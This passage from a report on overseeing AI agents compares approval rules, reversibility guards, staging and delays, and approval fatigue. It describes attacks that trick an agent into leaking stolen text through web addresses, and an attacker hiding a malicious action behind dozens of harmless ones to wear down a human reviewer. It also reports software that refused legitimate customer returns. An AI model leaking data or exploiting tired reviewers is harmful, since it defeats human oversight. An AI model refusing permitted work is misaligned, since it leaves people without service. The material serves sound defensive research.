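| Ask about high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any change (the read/write rule) | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility-based guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same guard, if reading a web page counts as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard tracks the agent's actions. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. Those actions include reading web pages, because the request goes to the site's owner, and an attacker can get the agent to put stolen text in the address. All 11 extra catches depended on including web page reads. A read/write rule that also covered web page reads might well have caught them too, so the result is better evidence for watching web access than for reversibility classes in general.

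The guard made only nine more requests than the read/write rule, an increase of 0.5%, but the difference varied by kind of work. All 11 extra catches came from tests set in Slack, a workplace chat program. In the 21 harmless Slack runs, the guard made 47 requests, 38% more than the read/write rule's 34. In office tasks such as handling email and files, the guard made slightly fewer requests than the rule.

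The guard did not make approval less of a burden. Of 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request, against 118 under the read/write rule. The researchers worked from recordings and nobody approved or refused anything, so the numbers show where a rule would have required approval, but not how much harm it would have prevented.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter approach, refusing any action that can't be undone well enough. Their software looks for steps that would undo the action and scores each from 0 to 1. If the person who wrote the rules is 90% confident in an undo step that loses 20% of the value, the step scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The software blocks the action if any step scores below 0.80.

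They tried this with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The average score for completing tasks went up in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five did worse at the shop. There the software often refused to process returns, 150 times for one model. A return has effects outside the shop's system that can't easily be reversed, but many customers call to request one. The fact that an action is irreversible is therefore a reason to ask someone first, but not enough reason to refuse.

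Even the gains at the airline may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one model, the full software raised the score by 0.080, while a cut-down version that refused almost every change raised it by 0.087. Weak agents made so many mistakes that doing nothing was often an improvement. The scores also don't measure harm, so Kang and colleagues can't say how many damaging actions the software stopped.

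### Holding an action back

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds back all the effects of an agent's job until it has checked them together. File changes go into a copy that only the agent can see, while messages and other outside effects wait in an outbox. After the check, the software releases or discards them all. Jim Gray's cash machine works on the same principle.

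Looking at the whole job can reveal a problem that no single step shows. Suppose an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and drafts a message to the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may give away the key. Cordon records that the message came from the logs, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

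Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky jobs. With no protection, the harmful effect went through every time. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 before they took effect, detected 5 too late, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers wrote the jobs around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks and built the imitations themselves, so its perfect score probably wouldn't hold elsewhere. The more reassuring result is that agents did about as well with Cordon as without it on two standard sets of harmless tasks.

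When a reviewer approved everything, staging raised the average job time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, or 23%. About 12 of those 31.4 seconds were spent waiting for approval, so the delay would be much longer if the reviewer were away. When the reviewer rejected the risky actions, jobs finished slightly faster than with no protection, because the agent stopped early.

Staging works only for tools whose effects the software can intercept, and the software can't recall an email after releasing it. Staging also doesn't suit steps that depend on an outside response. For example, an agent can't hold back a flight booking and also use the confirmation number to arrange an airport transfer. Either a person has to approve the flight before the agent books it, or the agent has to book one that it can cancel.

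Simple delays often provide much of the same protection. A firm can have its agent save emails as drafts for a clerk to read and send twice a day. It can hold payments to suppliers until the next morning, which costs almost nothing if the invoice isn't due for 30 days. It can also use soft deletion, which hides a record immediately and erases it later. The DAO's waiting period gave its investors a similar chance to act before the loss became final.

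Delays can also cause problems. The price of a flight may go up overnight, and a customer who is locked out of an account won't want to wait for the afternoon batch. Soft deletion keeps data that a customer may have asked the firm to erase. A delay is useless if nobody reviews the action during it, so each one needs a named person and a set time for the review.

The operator must also decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests asking again, falling back on a safe default, or giving up on the action. A wire to a new recipient shouldn't go out without the reviewer's approval. For a routine reply to a customer, sending the draft after a few hours may be better than not replying.

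### Approval fatigue

A person who approves hundreds of harmless requests will sooner or later approve a harmful one without reading it. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 60% at the 45th request and levelling off at 20%.

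With this reviewer, the safest policy was to ask about 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about every action let 57% through. Both figures are high because the software that chose what to ask about judged these actions poorly. The result also follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan didn't test any real people. Adopting 64% as a target would be a mistake, but extra requests plausibly do use up attention.

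An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue. In the same simulation, the attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A cautious policy that sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer wore the reviewer out, and the malicious action got through 40% of the time. A policy that sent 26% of them stopped the attack until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public service, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If an agent took 2,000 actions a day and that share held, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each irreversible action would need 8 minutes a day, compared with nearly 17 hours to review every action.

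The 0.8% is encouraging but rough, because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to label the actions and could not tell real work from tests. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo a lot. An agent that answers customers' emails will have a much higher share of irreversible actions, since Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of one. In the recordings that Waghmare and Sufi used, many of which involved customer service, their guard would have asked about 22% of the agent's actions in harmless runs, partly because it also asks about actions that someone could compensate for.

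The same study found that people supervise Anthropic's coding agent differently as they gain experience. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in fewer required approvals, but its conclusion fits the simulation. Watching the agent and interrupting it works for programming, where a wrong edit can sit for an hour without doing much damage, but not for a wire transfer, which goes through before anyone can interrupt it.

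An operator can reduce the number of approval requests by grouping similar ones, so that a clerk sees five related file changes together. Each request should also state how to undo the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if users always approve a type of action, the system could stop asking about it. This is risky, because a tired reviewer also approves everything. Before the operator removes a check, someone other than the original reviewer should examine a sample of the approved actions to see whether they were right.

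The earlier calculation assumed that the $2 check catches every error, but no real clerk will. For payments that the firm can't recover, the check is worth its cost only if the clerk catches at least 40% of the errors, because 40% of $5 is $2. Turan's simulated reviewer would fall to that level at the 55th request. An operator can measure its own reviewers by adding a few plainly wrong requests to the queue each week and counting how many they reject.
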